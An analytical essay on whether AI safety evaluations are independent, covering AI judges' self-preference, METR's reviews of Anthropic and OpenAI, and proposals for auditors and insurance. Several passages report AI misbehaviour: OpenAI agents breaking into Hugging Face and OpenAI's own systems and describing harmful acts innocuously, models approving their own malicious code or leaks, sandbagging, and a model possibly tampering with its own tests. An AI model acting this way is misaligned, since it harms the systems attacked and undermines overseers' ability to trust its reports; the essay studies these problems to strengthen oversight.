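A company's official verdict may hide disagreement among the people who reached it. On November 24, 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources, who thought the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast. Some insiders believed the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training.

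These employees know more than outsiders do, and they may lose money if their employer slows down, so their doubts deserve weight. But worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter, and two dozen sources are a small fraction of the staff of two large companies. The doubts also concern models that the companies had not released, so they support the decision to hold those models back but do not show that either company had wrongly approved an earlier one.

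OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Employees may already be using it to write code and do research, including work on the next model. Anthropic's policy therefore requires its risk reports to cover some models the public can't use. The company decides which ones by judging whether they are significantly riskier than the models it has already reported on.

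## AI models as judges of themselves and their relatives

Before Anthropic releases a Claude model, AI models test it in thousands of simulated situations. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes the procedure. One model, the investigator, takes a scenario from a list of about 1,150, plays the users and supplies the documents and tools. A second model, the judge, reads a transcript of what the new model wrote and did, and scores it on several dozen traits such as deception and flattery. Anthropic runs about 2,300 of these sessions for each model it tests, and one session can contain dozens of conversations.

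METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry into an incident at OpenAI, drew on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers had six days, which was too little time for people to read them all. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need over 30 years.

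The judge is often related to the model it grades, and sometimes it is the same model. A model that grades itself is being tested, and if it has just given an answer, it has also taken a position. It is less clear whether it has a stake, because it has something to lose from a bad grade only if it has goals that the grade would hinder. Developers run some of these tests to find out whether it has such goals. The developer's stake still matters, because the developer chooses the judge and writes its instructions.

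### A model that debugged its own tests

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged the risk that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". It judged that the risk was not significant in this case because it believed models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

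The second reason is partly circular. If Opus 4.6 had tampered with the tests, Anthropic might have found no evidence of that either. How much this matters depends on how much of the evidence passed through software the model had edited. Some of it probably did not, since Anthropic also used outside testers, trial use by its staff, and techniques for examining a model's internal workings.

The first reason is better because it resembles what Christensen recommends. It is based on how models trained in this way usually turn out, without relying on the tests in doubt. But Anthropic learned how its earlier models had turned out largely by testing them, so this reason is only as reliable as those older tests. The older tests probably relied less on help from models, since that reliance has been growing, according to the system card.

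A model with no bad goals could also spoil a test by accident. Anthropic warned that staff under pressure may accept code changes they don't fully understand. If a bug makes a dangerous ability look weaker than it is, staff would welcome the result and have little reason to look for the bug. They could check for such bugs by rerunning some of the tests on software that neither Opus 4.6 nor a close relative had written or changed.

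Anthropic now also has Claude comment on the company's conclusions. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) includes Claude's review of its alignment assessment, and Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the report's argument about misalignment. An objection from Claude could be useful because staff can check whether it is right. Claude's approval is worth much less because, as Reid pointed out, a man's own word can't settle whether he is honest.

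### Better answers or favouritism

*Self-preference* is a language model's tendency to rate its own output above that of other models. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models that were better at recognising their own news summaries also preferred them more strongly. The same year, Wataoka and colleagues attributed the preference to familiarity, because models gave higher scores to text that was easier for them to predict.

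Early studies had trouble telling favouritism from good judgement, because if a model writes better answers than its rivals, a fair judge will prefer them too. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrected for this by comparing the score a model gives its own answer with a "gold" judgement of the answer's quality, and counting only the excess as self-preference.

But a model might overrate a bad answer simply because it can't tell that the answer is bad. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated this from favouritism as follows:

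1. They found questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competing one.
2. They asked the judge to choose between the two, and recorded the probability it gave to its own.
3. They replaced its answer with a third model's answer that was also worse than the competing one, and asked again.
4. They subtracted the second probability from the first.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the self-preference measured by the older method remained. In a rerun of the 2024 experiment on news summaries, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a probability of just under 50 percent, about 20 points less than it gave other models' inferior summaries. Taken alone, the first figure would look like bias. The result calls for some caution because GPT-5, a relative of GPT-4, decided which summaries were inferior. If GPT-5 was lenient towards GPT-4, it would have marked only GPT-4's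 worst summaries as inferior, and those are the easiest to reject.

Some favouritism remained after the correction, and in one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, it grew with model size. On a broad multiple-choice exam, the smallest model tested favoured its own wrong answers by about 3 points, and the largest by about 19. The exact figure for the largest is uncertain because it got only 50 questions wrong, but favouritism rose steadily across the sizes in between.

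For someone deciding whether to trust a grade, how often the judge errs matters more than why. The largest Qwen model gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62 percent. Without the favouritism, the figure would still have been about 43 percent. Replacing the model with a judge from another family would solve only part of the problem, unless the new judge could also answer the questions.

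### Relatives as graders

Developers can avoid having a model grade itself by using a related model as the judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is enough. A judge from each of four families of freely downloadable models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers from every pair of families, but never saw its own answers. For each of 194 prompts, the judges saw every pair of answers in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total.

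To separate bias from answer quality, Awuni and colleagues kept the answers the same and changed the judge, much as Oostrom compared trials of the same drug with different sponsors. Qwen's answers got 62.0 percent of the Qwen judge's support and 54.4 percent of the other judges'. All four families got more support from their own judge, by between 3.4 percentage points (Llama) and 8.4 (Gemma), with an average of 6.7. Comparing how a judge treats its own family with how it treats the others would mix bias with quality. By that measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge had none, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst.

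Judges don't seem to favor their own family's answers because those answers are better. Two people who didn't know which models had written the answers agreed on 266 of 400 comparisons, and controlling for their verdicts left the preference about the same. Familiarity may explain much of it. On average, judges found each token of their own family's text about twice as predictable as other text, and controlling for this reduced the preference by 61 percent. Awuni and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation.

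An increase of 6.7 points could easily change a ranking, since it was larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent entries in the top ten of one public leaderboard. The judges were also unreliable in a more basic way, picking a different winner 55 percent of the time when the experimenters swapped the order of two answers. These models are older and weaker than the ones developers now use as graders, so today's figures may be quite different.

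### Knowing whose work it is

Hiding the author's name might help, as it might for Christensen's man with the CVs. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had models score selections rather than passages of their own writing, so there was little personal style to recognise. When the researchers hid who had made each selection, self-preference disappeared and a small effect in the opposite direction remained. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

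Taken with the results on familiar text, this suggests that removing the names works only if the style doesn't reveal the author. A developer could have another model paraphrase each answer before the judge reads it, but paraphrasing might also remove the fault the judge is supposed to find.

A model can also learn whose work it is judging from the layout of the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. The same action appeared either in a new conversation, where a user presented it, or as something the model itself had just done. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions when it appeared as their own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a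 new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own act.

The bias was stronger for bad work, so it also made models worse at telling good work from bad. When models rated code in a new conversation, working code outscored broken code about 99 percent of the time. This fell to 89 percent when they rated code in the same reply they wrote it in. Letting models reason more before rating didn't reliably help.

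Khullar and colleagues found that simply telling a model it had written something made little difference to its judgement, which seems to conflict with Chae and colleagues' experiment on labels. The tasks may explain this, since the first study used code, which either works or doesn't, and the second used a task with no correct answer. Forensic psychologists were likewise more partisan on the measure that left more to their judgement.

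Anthropic has tested its own models for this bias. It had them grade transcripts from a smaller Claude model, told them that either Claude or another company's model was responsible, and compared the scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave measurably more favourable scores to transcripts labelled as Claude's. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points out of 10, and an early version of Mythos Preview by less than 0.1, which could have been chance. This is good evidence that the label has little effect on the newer models' scores. It doesn't show whether they favour text that reads like their own, which Anthropic deliberately left out of the test, or actions they have just taken.

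### Lenient readers in an inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing cooperated without permission and broke into another company's systems. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the rest ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model.

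METR found that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and it worried that their summaries were too charitable. In one case, an agent described something harmful it was doing in innocent-sounding terms, and the analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second analyst review the case, it suggested that the first had perhaps been too harsh, because other agents had approved the action.

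The model doing the analysis had taken part in the misconduct under study. METR had no specific evidence that either analyst had understated the deception on purpose. It didn't notice any analyst lying, but it wasn't confident that it would have.

The inquiry can't show that kinship between the models caused the leniency. Most of the agents were a different model, and METR thought the summaries might also exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Taking the transcripts at face value seems a likelier explanation than favoring a related model. Researchers could test this by having models from several developers summarize the same transcripts, then comparing the summaries with a careful human reading of a few transcripts.

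### Which party each remedy removes

| Remedy | Party it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in a new conversation | A judge that has just committed itself to an answer | The model still judges its own work |
| An older model from the same developer | The model under test | Family resemblance and the developer's stake |
| A model from another developer | The model under test and its family | Mistakes common to many models, and the developer's stake if it picks the judge |
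| A person who reads some transcripts | All models, for those transcripts | The stake of anyone the developer employs |
| Planted cases with known answers | None | Every party, but with a measured error rate |

Anthropic used to use an older model as the investigator in its audits, so that models wouldn't grade their own output too kindly. It changed this for Mythos Preview because the new model was far better at drawing out surprising and worrying behaviour. Anthropic ran the audit twice, once with Opus 4.6 as both investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview in both roles. It saw no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself, and there was no measure on which one audit rated the new model significantly better than an older one while the other rated it significantly worse.

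That comparison would miss any bias the two judges share, and both are Claude models. Different models could also do the investigating and the judging. A transcript of a model misbehaving is evidence whichever model provoked it, so it makes sense to use the best available investigator, even if that is the model under test. Independence matters more for the judge, which decides whether the behaviour counts as bad.

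Anthropic also ran a smaller audit of an early version, with 362 sessions, in which models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all scored each transcript. This shows that a developer can let competitors' models grade an unreleased model. But Anthropic reported only the average of the three scores, so readers can't see whether the Claude judge was the most generous.

Human checks are most informative when people choose some transcripts at random. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read 1,000 transcripts for signs of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A researcher then reviewed the 20 it had flagged and found one case of behaviour related to sandbagging. This review could catch false alarms but not cases the grader had missed among the other 980. If the researcher had also read 100 of those at random and found nothing, they could have concluded with 95 percent confidence only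 that the 980 contained at most about 29 cases. Checking was hard in METR's inquiry because the analysts produced over a thousand pages and short extracts made little sense out of context.

Planted cases can reveal both missed faults and false alarms, because the developer knows which transcripts contain a fault. But Khullar and colleagues found that models are much more lenient towards work they have just produced than towards fixed examples from other sources. A monitor could therefore do well on a standard set of planted cases but badly in use. To measure this leniency, developers would have to include faulty actions the monitor itself had just taken.

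A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for such awareness in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, and criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. Those scores also came from an investigator model and a judge model. Developers could make planted cases harder to spot by using transcripts from ordinary work in which people have already confirmed a fault.

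## Outside reviewers of AI developers and their independence

Developers can also ask people outside the company to check their verdicts. FIGG hired an outside reviewer for its bridge, but it chose Louis Berger partly on price, and the review left out the joints. Developers also arrange most reviews of AI models privately. Brundage and colleagues note that contracts vary between reviews, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can strongly influence a review's timing, scope and publication.

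### Five parts of independence

A reviewer can be independent of a developer in some ways and not in others. (This means independence from a company, not Christensen's rule about setting aside one's own reasoning.) It depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Who chooses the reviewer?
2. Who pays?
3. Who decides what the reviewer examines, and how?
4. What may the reviewer see?
5. Who controls what the public reads?

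The choice of reviewer matters even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose that each of five reviewers would pass 98 percent of safe models and 20 percent of unsafe ones, and that their errors are unrelated. If one reviewer is picked at random, a safe model is 4.9 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. But if a developer can quietly try each reviewer until one passes its model, an unsafe model will get through 67 percent of the time, and a safe model is only about 1.5 times as likely to pass. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations can currently do this work. So a developer has little room to shop around, but it can still decide whether to have a review at all. The Forum thinks outside assessments should complement internal ones, and that developers should decide when to commission them and how deep they should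 go.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that payment never depends on the result. METR refuses payment for its assessments but accepts free use of models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need developers' fees to survive, unlike the pollution auditors in Gujarat, who needed the factories' fees. But donors can't give METR unreleased models, so it can do its most important work only if developers keep inviting it back.

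Reviewers may also have friends at the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. The last objection seems the strongest, because it would apply to any reviewer Anthropic invited, regardless of the reviewer's size or social ties.

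The third question covers the method as well as the topic. A model's score depends partly on the software that lets it use tools and keep track of a long task, and on how much computing the tester allows. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites British government tests in which a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance on hacking tasks by up to 59 percent. OpenAI therefore asks reviewers to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding tool. This tends to make a model look more capable, which is unlikely to hide dangerous abilities but does make the model easier to sell. Scores also depend on the reviewer's judgement. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, but lowered this to about six after discounting successes in which the model had cheated.

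METR's September 2026 review of Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates the last two questions. METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests itself. METR then drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. OpenAI's standard terms go further by requiring assessors to get written approval before publishing and by making the contract's terms confidential.

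### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's fullest published check of a developer's argument is its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which came out in May 2026. In the risk report, released that February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most tests of this ability had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

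The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45 percent, so even 16 such answers would not have shown that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent or letting people write in a figure.

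The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached Anthropic's next level of risk. It also asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered this a minor problem. Karnofsky's account of the pressure to find that models lacked such capabilities makes it look a little more serious, because employees would have known which answer was convenient.

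Five of the 16 participants first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about Opus 4.6 on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But METR asked for details and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, and had counted the missing answer as a no. METR proposed saying that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up, and that one had not directly answered.

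METR saw only summaries of these conversations but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Even so, the procedure could correct mistakes in only one direction, because Anthropic talked only to the five. If any of the other 11 had imagined too high a threshold, nobody asked them to reconsider.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument. It had tried to show that the model could not fully automate AI research, but partial automation could be dangerous too. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress might still speed up enormously.

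METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably true, but the company's original evidence did not adequately justify it, and METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence.

An outsider reading only the public report could not have discovered the missing answer. METR found it because it could ask questions, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report. But the process was slow. The review began on March 6 and came out on May 8, after Anthropic had announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

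Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it didn't, and it removed nothing. A veto is normally a serious threat to a reviewer's credibility because readers never learn about the reviews that were blocked. In this case, Anthropic had let METR say publicly from the start that a review was under way. If Anthropic had blocked publication, outsiders would at least have known that a review was missing, as they can when a registered drug trial goes unpublished.

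### What repeated agreement is worth

METR had already agreed with Anthropic twice. In October 2025, it accepted that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It thought some of Anthropic's conclusions might be overconfident, because Opus 4 could be doing a simple kind of misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. In March 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. But it noted that Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, so more might have gone undetected.

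Three agreements in a row could mean that the models were safe or that METR was lenient. They can't show how often METR would pass a dangerous model, because it isn't known to have reviewed one. Its criticisms are better evidence of its independence, since a reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would not have needed to make them.

In both of its 2026 reviews, METR also drew confidence from what had happened since the model's release, which Anthropic could not have known when it decided to release the model. The strength of this evidence depends on the danger being assessed. If a model had a one in ten chance of causing a major incident in its first few months, there would still be no incident nine times in ten, so the absence of one has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of safety. The months since release give stronger evidence that a model can't automate research, because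 some of its many users would probably have noticed if it could.

METR and Anthropic came closer to disagreeing about the company's next risk report, published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought Anthropic's models as of July 15 might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

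*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic said in the public version of the August report that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the indicators in the private version that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

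Anthropic's public statement was probably true, but it was just as compatible with a factor of 1.3. The buyer in Milgrom's model would assume the worst when a claim is this vague, and in this case she would have been about right. Most readers are less suspicious, so they needed to hear from somebody who had seen the private version.

### Four companies in one report

Early in 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together to find out whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their reasoning, and supplied private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very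 hard to stop.

These companies had no right to approve the published report, which METR considered a clear improvement on some earlier arrangements, but they could remove or anonymise private information about themselves. A company could also leave the project without any announcement until it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company took part and left. This option may have made companies more willing to join, but it also allowed any of them to avoid an embarrassing assessment.

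METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the project and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to resist. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Leaving out weak and marginal claims is good practice, but METR describes doing so for unflattering claims in particular. A reviewer who is stricter about those than about flattering ones will produce a report that is too kind, even if every sentence in it is true.

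### Rivals as reviewers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results that August. A rival has the necessary expertise and doesn't need the other company's money. But it may benefit if the other company looks bad, so its praise is more convincing than its criticism. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 model behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, which it had no obvious commercial reason to say. The result is more impressive because Anthropic had used similar tests in developing its own models.

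Two companies that expect to test each other again might also agree, without saying so, to go easy on each other. Because these models were already on sale, the tests could not affect the decision to release them.

### The terms of the inquiry at OpenAI

The company that AI agents from OpenAI broke into in July 2026 was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood did the work, on these terms:

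- **Time.** OpenAI first allowed two days on its premises, then invited the investigators back twice, for six days in all.
- **Period.** OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after July 13.
- **Questions.** The two sides agreed on seven, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. The inquiry did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate.
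- **Access.** The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI said that it had locked the model away after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- **Money.** METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.
- **Publication.** The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other private information.

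OpenAI had the power to redact the investigators' public report. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the investigators' conclusions, apart from removals the report mentions.

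The extra visits made a large difference. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI gave them a much fuller one. They checked it by choosing 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript each came from. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. The check was good, although the messages also came from OpenAI.

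Readers who discussed the inquiry online praised the investigators but objected to these terms. They thought the team was too small and the period too short, and asked why nobody outside the company had examined the later break-ins. Some said the inquiry was not independent at all, because OpenAI could edit the report and decline to invite anyone next time. One wanted investigators to have access and editorial freedom like that of the NTSB, which did not need FIGG's permission to investigate the bridge or publish its findings.

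The investigators partly agreed. They wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. The admission is credible because it makes their work look less independent. Their defence of the conclusions is harder to assess because readers can't see the drafts.

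OpenAI says it generally reviews outsiders' publications to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. On the same day, it published its own account, covering the weeks before and after the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI admitted it had missed early warning signs and had not known about the break-in until a week after it happened. OpenAI's account left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. METR had not seen the account before publication and did not check it, so the public has only OpenAI's word for what happened in the excluded months.

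### Verdicts without their evidence

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to them, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators who have seen the evidence can publish their conclusions instead. Anthropic requires them to have expertise, hold no shares in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

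The first results of this arrangement appear in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

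That right is valuable because a reader who knows that evidence is missing can be more cautious, but she still can't weigh that evidence herself. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Much like the Florida official who listened to FIGG's voicemail, the reader has to rely on someone else's assessment, though the outside reviewer, unlike FIGG, isn't judging its own work.

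| METR's work | Main evidence | Developer's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 report | The report, the survey questions and further private documents | Veto and redaction, neither used |
| Report on four companies | Internal models and company information | Redaction, or silent withdrawal before approval |
| Inquiry at OpenAI | Transcripts and messages from OpenAI | Redaction, used |
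| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mostly scores and answers from Anthropic | Editing, with METR approving the result |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed | Extensive internal data | Redaction, used on most of the key evidence |

A lack of redactions doesn't necessarily mean that a developer was open, because the reviewers may have seen little confidential information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report, and Anthropic removed nothing from the review. The assessment of research speed drew on far more private data and had much more of its evidence redacted.

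### What the law requires

No law required these reviews. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish their safety frameworks and explain their approach to catastrophic risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but a developer can comply by reporting that none did. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and was due to take effect in January 2027.

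Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, though the companies choose the evaluators. They may skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Signing is voluntary, but it is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026.

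In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, American developers also pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Like Anthropic's offer of access, this pledge depends on the companies remaining willing.

### Auditors and licensed verifiers

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of whole companies, including their security, their internal use of AI and the way they make decisions about safety. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do the two highest levels. To protect independence, the proposal includes:

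- public disclosure of financial ties
- standard contracts, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor
- a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry
- a separate body that audits the auditors

The people behind this proposal also have a stake. Several work for organisations that assess AI models or insure against their failures. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, founded AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI's funders include an AI insurance company and some current and former employees of AI developers. These interests don't make the safeguards a bad idea, and most of the safeguards would restrict auditors rather than help them.

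Other proposals would have governments license *independent verification organisations* to check developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire one. The verifier would audit how the developer handles risk and report to federal officials. The bill lapses if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Connecticut has already passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose approval would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. SB 813, a Californian bill that offered developers more protection, failed.

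An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by pointing out that Boeing would not decide alone whether an aircraft with a structural fault could fly. The 737 MAX complicates this comparison, because the regulator had the final say but depended on Boeing's employees for much of what it knew. Fathom, a group that campaigns for licensed verifiers, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for lesser harms. It accepts that competition between verifiers suits the voluntary part better.

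LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically still choose and pay their verifiers, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. A verifier that failed too many models could lose its customers. A government could take away a lenient verifier's licence, but that threat works only if somebody checks the verifier's work. Many auditors in Gujarat reported false readings even though they could lose their certificates.

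One way to avoid having developers pay their reviewers directly is to collect the money centrally. Tech Policy Press describes a plan for a fund that would choose and pay the assessors, with contributions from large companies and perhaps charities. In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers assigned the auditors and a similar fund paid them.

Even a completely independent auditor needs something definite to check, such as whether smoke exceeds a legal limit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that talk of auditing is therefore premature. She has tried to do this work, as part of the inquiry at OpenAI. Her argument counts against private reviews in particular, because other researchers can't improve a method or correct a judgement if they can't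 see the evidence behind it.

### Making insurers responsible

LawAI's alternative is to require developers to carry liability insurance. A verifier that wrongly approves a model may lose some reputation, but an insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay for the damage. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to examine the developer closely and to charge more, or refuse cover, if it finds problems. The developer could still choose its insurer, but an insurer that ignored risks to win business would risk losing its own money.

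This incentive is limited by how much the insurer could lose. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage and the policy pays at most $1 billion, the expected damage is $100 million, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. It therefore has little reason to demand a $5 million safeguard that would remove the danger. A higher policy limit would help, but only until the damage exceeded everything the insurer owned. Insurance is therefore better suited to moderate, fairly frequent harms than to the rare disasters that people fear most from frontier AI.

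Insurers also lack information they need. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that they can't see how the companies they insure use and govern AI, or whether those companies have the safeguards they claim. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways of checking such claims. Insurers that compete for customers may also settle for paperwork as evidence of safeguards.

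Insurance would therefore have to work alongside outside review. Brundage told Fortune that insurers, or large businesses that buy AI models, might start to demand audits. A developer that hires an auditor usually hopes to pass, but an insurer that hired the auditor itself would want to know about any problems before it signed the policy.
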